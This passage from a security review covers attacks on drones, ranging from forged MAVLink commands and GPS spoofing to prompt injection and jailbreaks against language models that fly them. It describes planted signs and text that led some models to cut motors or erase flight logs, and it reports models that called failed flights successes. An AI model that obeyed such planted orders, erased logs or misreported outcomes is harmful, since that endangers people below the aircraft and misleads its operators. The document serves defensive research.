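| A stranger forges a command by radio | Prevents it if the encryption also checks for changes | Prevents it if the aircraft has no other open link | Prevents it, except for the few unsigned messages |
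| A relay on the route alters a command | Does not prevent it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Another device on the private network sends a command | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it | Prevents it if the device has no key |
| Heavy traffic delays or blocks commands | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it |

The two methods work well together. A VPN hides the traffic, but CISA warns that it is only as secure as the devices connected to it. Signing stops other machines inside the VPN from commanding the autopilot unless they have the key.

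Neither guarantees that commands arrive. In another of Sonaglio and colleagues' experiments, a second subscriber on a commercial 5G core network sent unwanted traffic to the aircraft's connection, and 12 of 210 commands never arrived. When the traffic was bounced off another device, 34 of 209 were lost. During the first attack, the median round trip took 25 milliseconds, but the slowest one per cent of completed round trips took more than 600. The network showed both ends as connected throughout. Such a delay could make a ground-based policy lose control of the aircraft, even if every message were signed.

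### Redirecting an aircraft with ordinary commands

Konapalli and colleagues examined what happens after a forged command gets through, and whether legitimate commands could mislead ArduPilot itself. Most research on MAVLink attacks covers only the link.

The researchers read the source code for ArduPilot's multicopter software and traced how a command travels from the telemetry receiver, through the flight modes and control loops, to the motors. They also ran the software in simulation and built a multicopter with a Pixhawk flight controller, GPS and a telemetry radio. They used a separate hand-held transmitter for manual control.

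The analysis found that an attacker within radio range can redirect an aircraft in flight without exploiting a firmware flaw. On an unsigned link, ArduPilot treats a forged destination like one from the operator, and the control loops fly the aircraft there smoothly. An attacker could also replace the mission, imitate the pilot's stick inputs or change the stored home position. Changing the home position is particularly troubling because an aircraft that later loses its link and returns home as a safeguard could fly to a place the attacker chose.

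An attacker can also change parameters, which is slower but less visible. The researchers describe how altered control gains can make an aircraft unstable, and how raised fault thresholds can stop it from responding to signs of trouble. ArduPilot's crash detection, for example, acts only when several conditions hold for two seconds, including a tilt of at least 15 degrees and a horizontal speed below 10 metres per second. Konapalli and colleagues think the developers chose such conditions from experience, and that more rigorous simulation could find crashes that do not meet them.

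The study explains well how redirection works but gives little evidence of how reliably it works. It reports experiments validated in simulation and then repeated on hardware, but gives no number of trials, success rate or distance flown off course. It also lists simulation-based evaluation as future work. The code analysis supports the claim that ArduPilot would accept such commands, and Marty's thesis had already demonstrated attacks on real equipment, but neither is enough to estimate how often an attack would succeed against a particular aircraft.

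Signing would stop an outsider from sending these commands by radio. It would not stop a device that already holds the key.

### A valid signature on a bad command

A companion computer that controls a PX4 aircraft through signed MAVLink messages must hold the signing key. If a model on that computer chooses a landing spot in a crowd, because it misread a camera image or someone manipulated the model, the software still turns that choice into a MAVLink message, adds the current time and signs it. The autopilot accepts the command, as designed, because the signature is correct and the timestamp is fresh.

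Signing would not have stopped the planted orders in Ramos Silva and Burke's prompt-injection trials either, because the companion computer signs the model's commands, so an attacker who can influence the model doesn't need to steal the key. An intruder who takes over the companion computer can use the key directly.

If trusted devices share one key, any of them can impersonate another. The MAVLink standard allows a different key for each device, although its common C and Python libraries support only one per link. Separate keys would help an operator find the source of a bad command and cut off a single device, but they would not limit what each device may do.

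Some commands are harmful only at the wrong moment. ArduPilot's documentation lists conditions for releasing a parachute, including that the aircraft is not climbing. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which an attacker released the parachute during a climb because ArduPilot did not enforce this condition. A learned controller that mistook a climb for a fall could make the same error by sending a validly signed command.

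The autopilot may also carry out an authentic command in a way the sender did not intend. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes an ArduPilot command for setting down a package at a given latitude and longitude. ArduPilot accepts zero for both as a real location when it stores the mission, but later treats the zeros as a missing location and starts setting the package down wherever the aircraft is. Zero is also a common placeholder for a missing number. If a model filled in zeros for an unknown destination, the companion computer would sign the command, and ArduPilot would begin the delivery at the aircraft's current position.

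## Can false sensor data mislead a learned controller?

An attacker who cannot send commands to an aircraft may still be able to change what its sensors measure, and both learned and conventional controllers act on the false readings. In real flights, researchers have drawn three commercial drones too close to the person they were following and switched a fourth drone's camera tracker to the wrong person. The evidence that a false GPS position can mislead a trained policy comes only from simulation.

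### How a false position gets past the estimator

PX4's estimator, an extended Kalman filter, predicts the aircraft's position from its last estimate and its motion. It then corrects the prediction with each new GPS reading:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction).

The gain *K* sets how far a reading moves the estimate. PX4 ignores a reading if it differs from the predicted value by more than an allowed limit. A GPS position that suddenly jumps by 50 metres should fail this check. A position that drifts slowly can pass, because each accepted reading moves the estimate a little and PX4 makes its next prediction from the new estimate.

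Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, fed drifting positions to a simulated PX4 aircraft. Over 35 seconds, the aircraft's estimated position moved about 39 metres from its true position, or 1.1 metres per second, and the ratio never exceeded 1. An attacker doing this by radio would have to transmit false GPS signals while tracking the aircraft's true position by radar or by eye.

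A stricter monitor can catch a slow drift, but it also raises false alarms. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes one that smooths the differences between readings and predictions and looks for an unusual peak. Its designers aimed for false alarms in 5 per cent of attack-free runs. They got one false alarm in ten runs, but ten runs are too few to establish the real rate.

Sound at the right pitch makes the vibrating part inside a gyroscope resonate, so the gyroscope reports a rotation that isn't happening. Konapalli and colleagues point out that ArduPilot's control loops use acceleration and rotation readings as feedback, so a false reading corrupts stabilisation directly. Camera images usually go straight to a perception model or a policy, and PX4's position check doesn't examine them.

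Few researchers have tested false GPS signals in real flight, partly because transmitting them is often illegal. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) cites national rules against doing so and instead sends false positions to a real PX4 flight controller in modified MAVLink messages. This method tests the estimator but bypasses the GPS receiver, so it doesn't measure how hard the radio part of the attack is.

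### Why a policy may react differently

False GPS data causes a predictable error in a conventional position controller. If the reported position is ten metres east of the true position, the aircraft stops ten metres west of its target.

A policy's mistakes are harder to predict because false data can give it a combination of inputs that was absent from its training. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) notes that an attack can change what a policy observes without changing the aircraft's physics. So training on many masses and motor strengths, which helps a policy handle a damaged rotor, may not help it handle false position data.

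Jung and colleagues attacked a policy that flies to a target while avoiding obstacles. Its network first extracts features from a depth image, then combines them with the target's distance and direction to output a speed and a turn every tenth of a second. Jung and colleagues consider this common design vulnerable because the target's distance and direction enter near the end of the network, where they strongly influence the output, and because the same network has to balance reaching the target against avoiding a collision.

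In one experiment, an obstacle was 100 metres ahead of the aircraft and a target was 150 metres ahead. Without an attack, the policy flew around the obstacle. When the attack shifted the policy's position input by 0.1 metres per step, the aircraft flew into the obstacle, both with the target directly behind it and with the target 30 metres to one side. The depth images were genuine throughout.

Jung and colleagues showed only a few example paths and gave no success rate. They also tested the estimator and the policy in separate simulators, so nobody has shown the whole attack working on one aircraft. They did not attack a conventional obstacle-avoiding planner for comparison. A planner that treats obstacles as impassable, however attractive the target behind them, might do better, although a drifting position estimate could distort its map too.

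An attacker who knows the policy's network can calculate the input changes that harm it most. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) suggests that an attacker could approximate an unknown policy by training a copy on the positions and velocities that aircraft broadcast without encryption.

Much cruder attacks work regardless of what is flying the aircraft. GPS jamming removes position data rather than falsifying it. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) cites a news report that jamming brought down 46 drones at a Hong Kong show.

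### ARMOR: training a policy to fly through an attack

In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to keep flying while an attacker falsifies its sensor data. The attacker can spoof GPS and the optical-flow camera, disturb the gyroscope and accelerometer with sound, and disturb the compass with electromagnetic signals. The attacker operates intermittently from fixed locations and cannot alter the motors or the onboard software.

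As with RAPTOR, a student network learns from a teacher in simulation:

1. **Teacher.** This network receives the aircraft's measured state along with the truth about the attack: which sensor is false, by how much and for how long. It compresses all this into a summary of 20 values, with an estimate of its own uncertainty. The policy learns to fly by reinforcement learning, using only this summary.
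2. **Student.** A second network receives the last 200 measured states and no information about the attack. It learns to produce the same summary as the teacher, and then takes the teacher's place. The policy itself stays unchanged.

The student's training minimises

‖*l*<sub>S</sub> − *l*<sub>T</sub>‖² + ‖*a*<sub>S</sub> − *a*<sub>T</sub>‖² + *C*,

where *l* is the summary, *a* is the command the policy gives in response, S and T stand for student and teacher, and *C* is a penalty for misidentifying the type of attack. The history matters because a single false position can look normal, while a sequence of them may not fit the aircraft's other readings.

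Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with two earlier methods. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a policy against a second network optimised to make it fail. The Hybrid Recovery Policy (HRP) switches between a learned policy and a conventional stabilising controller. A mission succeeded if the aircraft finished within five metres of its goal.

| Sensor attacked | HRP success | HRP crashes | RARL success | ARMOR success |
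|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 40% | 50% | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | 32% | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | 30% | 50% | 80% | 83% |
| Compass | 62% | 15% | 92% | 94% |
| Optical flow | 46% | 30% | 83% | 90% |

Neither RARL nor ARMOR crashed in these tests. An ordinary policy, trained without attacks, crashed every time under the GPS and gyroscope attacks, so training against attacks helps. ARMOR led RARL by only two to seven percentage points but needed about half as much training.

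ARMOR's lead over RARL is much larger on attacks absent from training. After training only on false GPS data, RARL never succeeded against a gyroscope attack and crashed in 60 per cent of trials, while ARMOR succeeded in 60 per cent and never crashed. After training only on gyroscope attacks, RARL succeeded against false GPS data in 5 per cent of trials and ARMOR in 70 per cent.

Slow GPS drift remained harder for ARMOR to handle than the other GPS attacks. ARMOR succeeded in 81 per cent of these trials without crashing, but its average position error rose from 0.1 to 3.2 metres. An error of that size still counts as success under the five-metre rule, but it could put an aircraft into a wall on a narrow street.

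Dash and colleagues ran all of these tests in one simulator with one model of quadcopter. They tested no purely conventional controller under attack, so ARMOR's results don't show whether learned controllers are more or less vulnerable than conventional ones.

### Blocking the control loop at the worst moment

An attacker can also block the controller's commands without altering the sensor data. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose when to block commands to a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. While the network blocks the link, the motors keep following the last command they received.

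The adversary can block for up to eight steps of 0.04 seconds before choosing again. It gains reward when the aircraft crashes and when there is an increase in *V*, a number that grows as the aircraft moves away from a steady hover. It loses reward for time spent blocking, so it learns to crash the aircraft with as little blocking as possible.

The trained adversary crashed all four controllers in every trial. One was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a conventional controller that calculates its commands from a mathematical model of the aircraft. The other three were policies trained to send commands less often, each with an LQR as a backup. The table gives the average blocking time per crash in seconds and compares the adversary with two simple rules.

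| Controller | Trained adversary | Blocking in a fixed rhythm | Blocking whenever it would raise *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, a command every 0.04 s | 0.76 | 1.99 | 2.07 (58% of trials crashed) |
| Policy, about every 0.11 s | 1.07 | 0.60 | 1.56 |
| Policy, about every 0.21 s | 1.24 | 0.64 | 1.85 |
| Policy, about every 0.26 s | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.83 |

The policies were not consistently easier to crash than the LQR. Two of them withstood more blocking by the trained adversary than the LQR did, although blocking at a fixed rhythm crashed those two faster than the adversary did. The backup could not prevent the policies from crashing because its commands also had to use the blocked link.

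Haroon and colleagues also derived a minimum amount of blocking. In a simplified linear model, each blocked step multiplies *V* by at most *G*², so the number of blocked steps *N* before a crash must satisfy

*N* ≥ log(*V*<sub>crash</sub>/*V*<sub>start</sub>) / (2 log *G*).

For this quadrotor, *G* is 1.26 and the numerator is 2.21, which gives at least five steps, or 0.2 seconds. The attacks in the table took at least three times as long. The formula is useful to designers because its result depends on the aircraft and they can calculate it before any test.

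The attacker doesn't need perfect information. Against the policy in the last row, the attacker crashed the aircraft in every trial, even when it had noisy measurements or could see only the aircraft's position and angle.

These controllers had no autopilot beneath them to keep the aircraft steady, so the result applies best to a low-level policy that flies the aircraft over a link from another computer. On average, the LQR crashed after a total blocking time shorter than PX4's default Offboard timeout.

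### Drones that follow the wrong thing

The strongest physical tests involve cameras. A target-following drone typically draws a box around a person in the image and flies so that the box stays centred and the same size. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the box shrinks to half its width, the drone halves its distance from the person to restore the box's original width.

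*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a printed umbrella to draw in drones that follow a person by camera. The tracker locks onto a small part of the umbrella's pattern, so its bounding box shrinks and the drone moves closer, as it would if the person were farther away. The person being followed can do this without access to the drone. The team tested the attack on three commercial drones, with ten flights each, without knowing how their tracking software worked.

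| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Came within 9 metres in six flights, and within 6 metres in three of them |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Came within 0.5 metres, close enough to hit, in six flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Came within 0.5 metres in eight flights |

A net gun can reach nine metres, and Xie and colleagues used one to capture a Mini 4 Pro. None of the Mini's flights ended within 0.5 metres. Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. The team also reports 100 per cent success against tracking models they knew fully, but in those tests a person carried the drone forward by hand, so the ten-flight results are better evidence about real aircraft.

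In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to attack the gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. The sound disturbs the gimbal's gyroscope, so the gimbal corrects for a movement that never happened and swings the camera. Software tracking one person may then switch to another standing nearby. In ten trials with an industrial drone hovering at about five metres, the drone's built-in tracker switched to the wrong person in six and lost both people in two.

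The acoustic attack on a drone's gimbal requires far more access than one using an umbrella. Li and colleagues studied an identical gimbal beforehand and attached a sound-producing device to the drone's own gimbal. On a test bench, the attack also worked with an unattached speaker, but the speaker was only about ten centimetres from the gimbal. The paper's overall figure of 95.5 per cent for switched or lost targets is an average across eleven sets of trials, ten of which were done on the bench.

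The sound attack works on trackers with and without learning. In bench tests, KCF, a tracker that uses no neural network, switched targets in 70 per cent of trials, and SiamRPN, a neural-network tracker, did so in 90 per cent. In simulation, Li and colleagues found that trackers that compare people's appearance were often easier to switch, because they were good at finding another person once the camera had moved.

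To defend against the attack, Li and colleagues suggest shielding the gyroscope from sound or checking the gimbal's motion readings against the movement visible in the image. Doubling the camera's frame rate to 60 images a second also made the attack less successful in simulation. Software that looks for inconsistent tracking has done less well. Xie and colleagues tested two such detectors on recorded video. PercepGuard caught 61 per cent of the basic umbrella attacks but only 3 per cent after they adapted the pattern to evade it. VOGUES still caught 52 per cent of adapted attacks, but it also raised an alarm for 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas.

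### False depth and obstacle avoidance

Depth errors from a camera can make a drone brake unnecessarily or hit an obstacle. *SoK* (2025) describes this sequence for autonomous vehicles in general: a physical object causes a depth error, which causes a planning error, which leads to sudden braking or a collision.

In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two views. The scratch produced a streak of glare, and within it the camera reported a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. The clean second lens did not prevent the error, and three software defences failed to stop the attack in their tests. The attacker has to touch the camera, though an accidental scratch might conceivably cause a similar fault.

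*DepthVanish* (2025) covers the more dangerous opposite case, in which printed patches are designed to be invisible to stereo depth estimation. It proposes defences including combining several ways of measuring depth. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* also recommends checking camera images against lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and rejecting visual data that doesn't match.

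Neither depth attack was tested on a drone, so it is uncertain how an aircraft would respond. A planner that combines many images might discard a false surface that appears briefly, but a lasting streak on the lens would appear in every image.

### False reports to a language model that schedules a swarm

A language model may receive sensor data as a table of numbers. An attacker can falsify those numbers without planting any written instructions.

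In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) simulated three drones collecting data from 20 ground sensors. Every five seconds, a model with 8 billion parameters read each sensor's reported backlog, battery energy and signal loss, and chose which sensors the drones should serve. The researchers scored each mission by the number of data packets lost.

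The attacker multiplied or divided the reported values by three, making some sensors look urgent and hiding others that really were. Average losses rose from 40 packets to 125. Homaei and colleagues then tested five layers of defence:

1. **Origin and range.** A cryptographic tag shows that the report came from the right software, and a range check rejects physically impossible values.
2. **Independent prediction.** The system calculates the expected signal loss from the drones' positions and the expected energy from past service, and compares both with the report.
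3. **Backlog arithmetic.** A sensor's backlog must change by the packets that arrived minus those a drone collected.
4. **Schedule check.** If the model's plan neglects a sensor for too long, the system repairs the plan.
5. **Fallback.** After repeated rejections, a simple fixed scheduler replaces the language model. This layer also keeps a log that reveals tampering.

The third layer catches false reports that look plausible individually. Suppose a sensor holds 40 packets, a drone collects 24 and 2 new ones arrive, leaving 18. If an attacker inflates every report by half, the reported counts are 60 and then 27. But at least 36 of the 60 packets should remain after the drone collects 24, so the second report implies that minus 9 packets arrived, which is impossible.

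Detecting the attack did not by itself protect the mission. When the first layer rejected a report, the system used the last accepted report instead. This layer cut the share of time slots in which the attacker's exact schedule took effect from 6.6 to 0.1 per cent, but losses rose to 224 packets, 79 per cent more than with no defence. Against an attacker who controlled the software that writes the reports, and could therefore tag false ones correctly, adding the second layer raised losses by 74 per cent. Under a continuous attack, the system accepted no new reports, so the model kept planning from old ones while the real backlogs grew.

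The fixed scheduler cut losses to about 89 packets in both cases, still more than twice the normal level. The schedule check detected nothing against the first attacker, but it reduced losses to 93 packets by limiting the harm a bad plan could do. Attackers who knew the checks and stayed within them could make only small changes, so with all five layers active, losses were 2 to 8 per cent above normal.

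The drones followed predetermined routes in this simulation, so the study measures lost data and gives no evidence about crashes. Its warning about old data applies to the replacement rule the team tested. Homaei and colleagues suggest replacing a rejected signal reading with the value calculated from the drones' positions, but have not tested this.

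## Can planted instructions take over a language model that flies a drone?

Planted text can give a language model a different task, unlike false sensor readings, which give it wrong facts to plan from. In simulation, planted text has made some models choose a dangerous landing site or cut a drone's motors, while other models refused. Most of the evidence from real hardware comes from a small ground robot.

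### Why a model cannot keep orders and data apart

An autopilot can tell a command from a sensor reading by the type of message, and message signing can show that the sender held the key. A language model has no equivalent, because the developer's standing instructions, the operator's request and the replies from every tool all reach it in one sequence of text. Developers put labels between the parts, but the model processes those labels along with the rest of the text.

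Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace prompt injection to the lack of separation between trusted and untrusted input. A model calculates how much weight to give each part of its input, and planted text that resembles a trusted instruction can draw weight away from the real one. Training can make a model less likely to follow such text, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore it.

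The model can't ignore all outside text. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that an agent has to disregard the planted instruction while keeping the useful data around it. For example, if a map service returns a hospital's coordinates followed by an order to cut the motors, the model has to use the coordinates and ignore the order.

An attacker has several ways to get text in front of the model:

| Route | Who could plant the text | Example |
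|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Anyone who can put a sign in view | A notice on a roof |
| Map services | Anyone who can edit a listing or controls the service | An order in a place's description |
| Other tool replies | Anyone who can change a file, log or web page the model reads | An order in a stored flight log |
| Operator chat | Anyone with access to the chat, or the author of text the operator pastes into it | An order in a forwarded job description |

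Planted instructions can reach the model through the camera only if it receives images, and DroneServer's models did not. DroneServer passes text from a map service to the model as data, which Ramos Silva and Burke say reduces the risk of injection but does not prevent it. In *PINA*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) warn that an injection against a navigation agent can lead to unsafe routes and failed missions.

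### Signs that redirect a drone

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed printed signs to mislead models that make decisions from camera images. The attacker doesn't touch the vehicle or break into its software. In this "black-box" attack, the attacker can send the model images and see its answers but cannot inspect its internal workings. However, the attack assumes that the attacker knows the vehicle's task and the developer's standing instructions, which an outsider may not.

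An automated search chooses the sign's wording and colours. The attacker cannot know exactly what image the drone will take, so the search looks for one sign that works in many views. It maximises

the number of images *i* for which *f*(*p*, *I*<sub>i</sub> + sign) = *y*,

where *f* is the model, *p* its instructions, *I*<sub>i</sub> an image of the scene and *y* the answer the attacker wants.

The team tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open-weight InternVL2.5. The table shows how often each gave the attacker's answer.

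| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a rooftop, images used to design the sign | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Choosing a rooftop, new images | 71.4% | 52.2% |
| Finding a car from the air, images used to design the sign | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Finding a car from the air, new images | 91.0% | 66.5% |
| Real ground robot, sign on the obstacle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Real ground robot, sign beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

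Without a sign, GPT-4o never gave the attacker's answer in the aerial tests, but InternVL2.5 did in about 15 to 22 per cent of cases, so part of the attack's apparent success rate against InternVL2.5 is ordinary error. For the car-finding task, Burbano and colleagues also give a headline figure of 95.5 per cent, which their university, UC Santa Cruz, repeats. The table gives the detailed results, which are slightly lower.

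In the car-finding task, a drone searches for a particular police car. Ordinary detection software finds the cars in the image, and the model decides which one matches the description. The attacker labels a civilian car as the police car, so the drone would follow the wrong vehicle.

For the ground-robot test, the team parked a second robot in the way, so the right answer was to stop. They scored the model's answers to photographs from the robot's camera, taken in different positions and lighting. One of GPT-4o's answers included a note that moving forward could cause a collision, but the model still chose to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

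Wording mattered more than appearance, but signs worked best when both were chosen well. In the rooftop test with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time, those with poor wording in optimised colours 6.3 per cent, and those with well-chosen words in optimised colours 72.8 per cent. A passer-by with a hand-lettered notice would probably do much worse than an attacker who had tested signs on the same model.

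### No real drone flew in the landing test

Most of the landing results come from still images. The model saw two simulated rooftops, one empty and one crowded, and chose which to land on. The attacker put the sign on the crowded one.

Burbano and colleagues also connected the model to a drone in the flight simulator AirSim, where one roof was clear and the other had debris on it. Without a sign, the drone landed on the clear roof every time. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on the roof with debris, it went there in 92 per cent of runs, despite changes in its height, viewing angle and lighting.

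This shows that the wrong answer can persist throughout an approach, but it leaves out the difficulties of a real flight, such as glare or a sign too small to read from the air. A real aircraft might also carry a distance sensor that detects the debris. Without that sensor, nothing would cause the autopilot to reject the landing command, because the command would be ordinary and both roofs could lie inside the geofence.

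### Useful signs and misleading ones

A developer could block these attacks by removing all text from the camera image, but Burbano and colleagues argue that vehicles sometimes need to read signs, for example when a person directs traffic around an accident. They also consider it impractical to accept only authenticated instructions in public places, where a vehicle cannot know in advance whom it will need to obey.

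Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested whether models can tell useful signs from misleading ones. They gave seven models a user's instruction and an image containing text that conflicted with it. Some of the text was helpful, such as a warning that the paint on a table was wet, and some was meant to divert the model to a different task. The tests covered image editing and household robot tasks.

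Most of the models could read the text, but reading it well did not lead to good decisions. GPT-5 usually left the text out of its plans, even when it was a useful warning. Gemini and Claude used it more often but also followed more of the misleading instructions.

Misleading text succeeded far less often in image editing with GPT-4o than in CHAI. Plain text diverted the model in 7.8 per cent of cases, and the most effective wording in 28.7 per cent. One likely reason is that the user had already given a clear instruction, which the text had to override. In CHAI's landing test, the operator asked which roof was safe, and the sign supplied an answer.

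Chang and colleagues' defence splits the decision into three model calls:

1. **Observation.** The first call writes down every instruction, warning or symbol in the image.
2. **Judgement.** The second compares these with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, and labels them helpful or misleading.
3. **Planning.** The third plans the action. It ignores a misleading sign, but if the label is "helpful", it sets aside the user's instruction and works from the sign.

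In image editing with GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of misleading text to between 0.7 and 5.3 per cent, depending on the wording, while the model still followed at least 80 per cent of the helpful text. A simple filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked the helpful ones along with the misleading ones.

The judgement step is essential. When Chang and colleagues used only the observation step, Gemini followed misleading text in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent with no defence. Asking a model to look for text can make it more likely to obey that text. The judgement step is also a weak point, because one wrong "helpful" label lets the sign's text determine the plan.

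The defence did much worse against invisible changes to the image's pixels. When an attacker with full access to the model's internals tuned these changes, they succeeded in 85 to 94 per cent of cases without the defence and 34 to 56 per cent with it. This attack is less practical against a drone's camera than against an uploaded image, and it rarely worked on any model except the one the attacker had tuned it for.

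The drone evidence for this defence is a single example, which is too little to estimate a success rate. Chang and colleagues recreated CHAI's rooftop scene with a "Safe to land" sign on a roof with people on it. An unprotected Qwen model chose that roof, and the protected system chose the other one.

Making three calls in sequence also slows the decision. At 0.79 seconds each, the median for Tayar and colleagues' onboard model, the calls would take about 2.4 seconds. An aircraft at PX4's default cruising speed covers 12 metres in that time, so it would be safer to hover while the model decides.

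### DroneServer's injection mission

In their injection mission, Ramos Silva and Burke tested planted text against models that were commanding real autopilot software. The text contained orders to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs, along with an invented "authorisation code". They ran ten trials for each model in the main campaign.

| Model | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
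| Grok 4.20, reasoning off | Main campaign | Cut the motors in all ten trials and erased the logs in six |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning on | Main campaign | Refused every time |
| GPT-5.2 | Main campaign | Cut the motors in one ArduPilot trial |
| The other eight models | Main campaign | Carried out no destructive command |
| Qwen3-235B-thinking | One, through a service that resells access to models | Cut the motors |
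| Gemma-4-e4b | One, on a laptop | Cut the motors |
| One model on a real aircraft | One | Refused, and the aircraft never armed |

In every main-campaign trial where a model cut the motors, the simulated aircraft was on the ground and disarmed, so the trials do not show whether the same models would have obeyed in mid-air.

GPT-5.2 failed partly because the server did not require confirmation before cutting the motors. The model called an emergency-stop function in the mode that cuts them, then refused to climb or erase the logs. Ramos Silva and Burke first scored this trial as a pass because they blamed the missing confirmation check, but later changed it to a failure. They have since added the check.

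Qwen3-235B-thinking, with 235 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-e4b, with about 4 billion, both followed the planted text, so size did not protect a model. Reasoning protected Grok but not Qwen3-235B-thinking, which is also a reasoning model.

The eight models that never obeyed the planted order were tested with only one planted text. An attacker who could revise the text after each refusal, much as CHAI's search revises its signs, might do better. The mission also used no map service, so it doesn't show how often an order hidden in a map listing would succeed.

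### Why the "are you sure?" code failed

DroneServer's confirmation step, the warning with a one-time code, runs entirely between the server and the model, so no person sees it. The warning describes the command's consequence and tells the model not to proceed if the order came from outside text. When the model returns the code, the server checks that it is recent and belongs to the same sender and command.

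The code shows only that the sender has read the server's reply. The server did reject every invented code in the trials, including the one in the planted text, and a model that requests a motor cut by accident has a chance to reconsider. But a model that is still following the planted text receives the genuine code and can return it.

A stronger warning in the message would not fix this, because the warning is also text, and the model could still follow the attacker's text instead. Ramos Silva and Burke propose, but have not built, a confirmation step that bypasses the model entirely. For example, the operator could approve the command by pressing a button.

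A model that could operate the computer displaying such a button might be able to press it. The operator should see the exact command the server received instead of relying on the model's description, because models in the same benchmark reported 62 failed flights as successes. Waiting for a person need not delay a safe recovery, because DroneServer already requires no code for emergency stops that land the aircraft or send it home.

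Some newer systems let a model write a short program that calls the tools for it. Ramos Silva and Burke point out that such a program could return the code automatically, so even the model would never read the warning.

A confirmation button would guard only against commands that somebody had classified as dangerous. A planted instruction to fly to a different field would not trigger it, because it uses an ordinary movement command. Fixed limits, such as DroneServer's altitude ceiling and geofence, still apply to movement commands because these limits do not depend on confirmation from the model.

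### Planning before reading outside data

Another approach is to decide what the model may do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Ramos Silva and Burke cite *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, among other works, for the principle that safety should come from checks around a model. *IPIGuard* (2025) applies a similar idea to tools. The model first works out which functions the user's task requires, and the system then restricts its ability to call others during the task.

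Suppose an operator asks a drone to photograph a barn and return. The plan needs functions for taking off, flying to a point, taking a photograph and returning home. If a web page about the barn contains an order to cut the motors, the model may try to call the function that does this, but the system blocks the call because that function is not in the plan.

The restriction helps less when the attack uses a permitted function. A list that allows "go to this point" does not by itself limit the destination, so a false map listing could still supply the wrong coordinates. CHAI's rooftop attack is even harder to block this way, because the operator wants the model to look at the roofs and choose one, and the attacker only needs to influence that choice.

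Wang and colleagues found the same difficulty in software agents. Many defences score well in tests because they suppress outside information, but do badly when the agent must act on what it finds. They built a benchmark of such tasks and tested eight defences on it. None combined strong security, full usefulness and low delay. Some that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run, while others refused so early that the agent could not finish complex tasks. Filters that only checked the text were faster but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

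Zhong and colleagues (2026) proposed IPI², a defence specifically for drones, which Ramos Silva and Burke cite but did not test. It uses physical invariants, relationships that must hold under the laws of physics. For example, an aircraft's change in position must match its velocity over time. Such a check could expose planted text claiming that the aircraft has landed when its height has not changed. It would be less useful against a "Safe to land" sign, because flying to a crowded roof breaks no physical law.

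### When the operator is the attacker

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to carry out a harmful request it would normally refuse. It differs from prompt injection in who controls the input. *PIPETTE* explains that in a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the task itself is harmful, so the model only needs to refuse.

A malicious drone operator can bypass several defences, because they already have the login and the signing key and can press the confirmation button. The remaining defences are the model's refusal, limits the operator cannot change, and any separate software that checks the model's plan.

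A model's refusal of harmful requests is a weak defense on its own. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes an earlier set of attacks, BadRobot, that give the robot a new role, exploit differences between its words and its actions, or make a harmful request sound ordinary. Another attack, RoboPAIR, automatically rewrites a prompt until the attack succeeds.

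In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) asked a planner that used GPT-4o to cause seven kinds of harm, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. Direct requests succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time, but the RoboPAIR attack raised this to 92.3 per cent.

Their defence, RoboGuard, uses a second language model that never reads the operator's prompt:

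1. A designer writes general rules in advance, such as "do not harm people".
2. The second model reads these rules and a map of the robot's surroundings. It turns each rule into a precise condition for that place, for example that the robot must not enter the area where a person is standing.
3. The software joins the conditions with "and", φ<sub>safe</sub> = φ<sub>1</sub> ∧ φ<sub>2</sub> ∧ … ∧ φ<sub>n</sub>, so a plan must meet all of them.
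4. A conventional program checks the plan against φ<sub>safe</sub>. If the plan fails, the robot follows the safety conditions instead.

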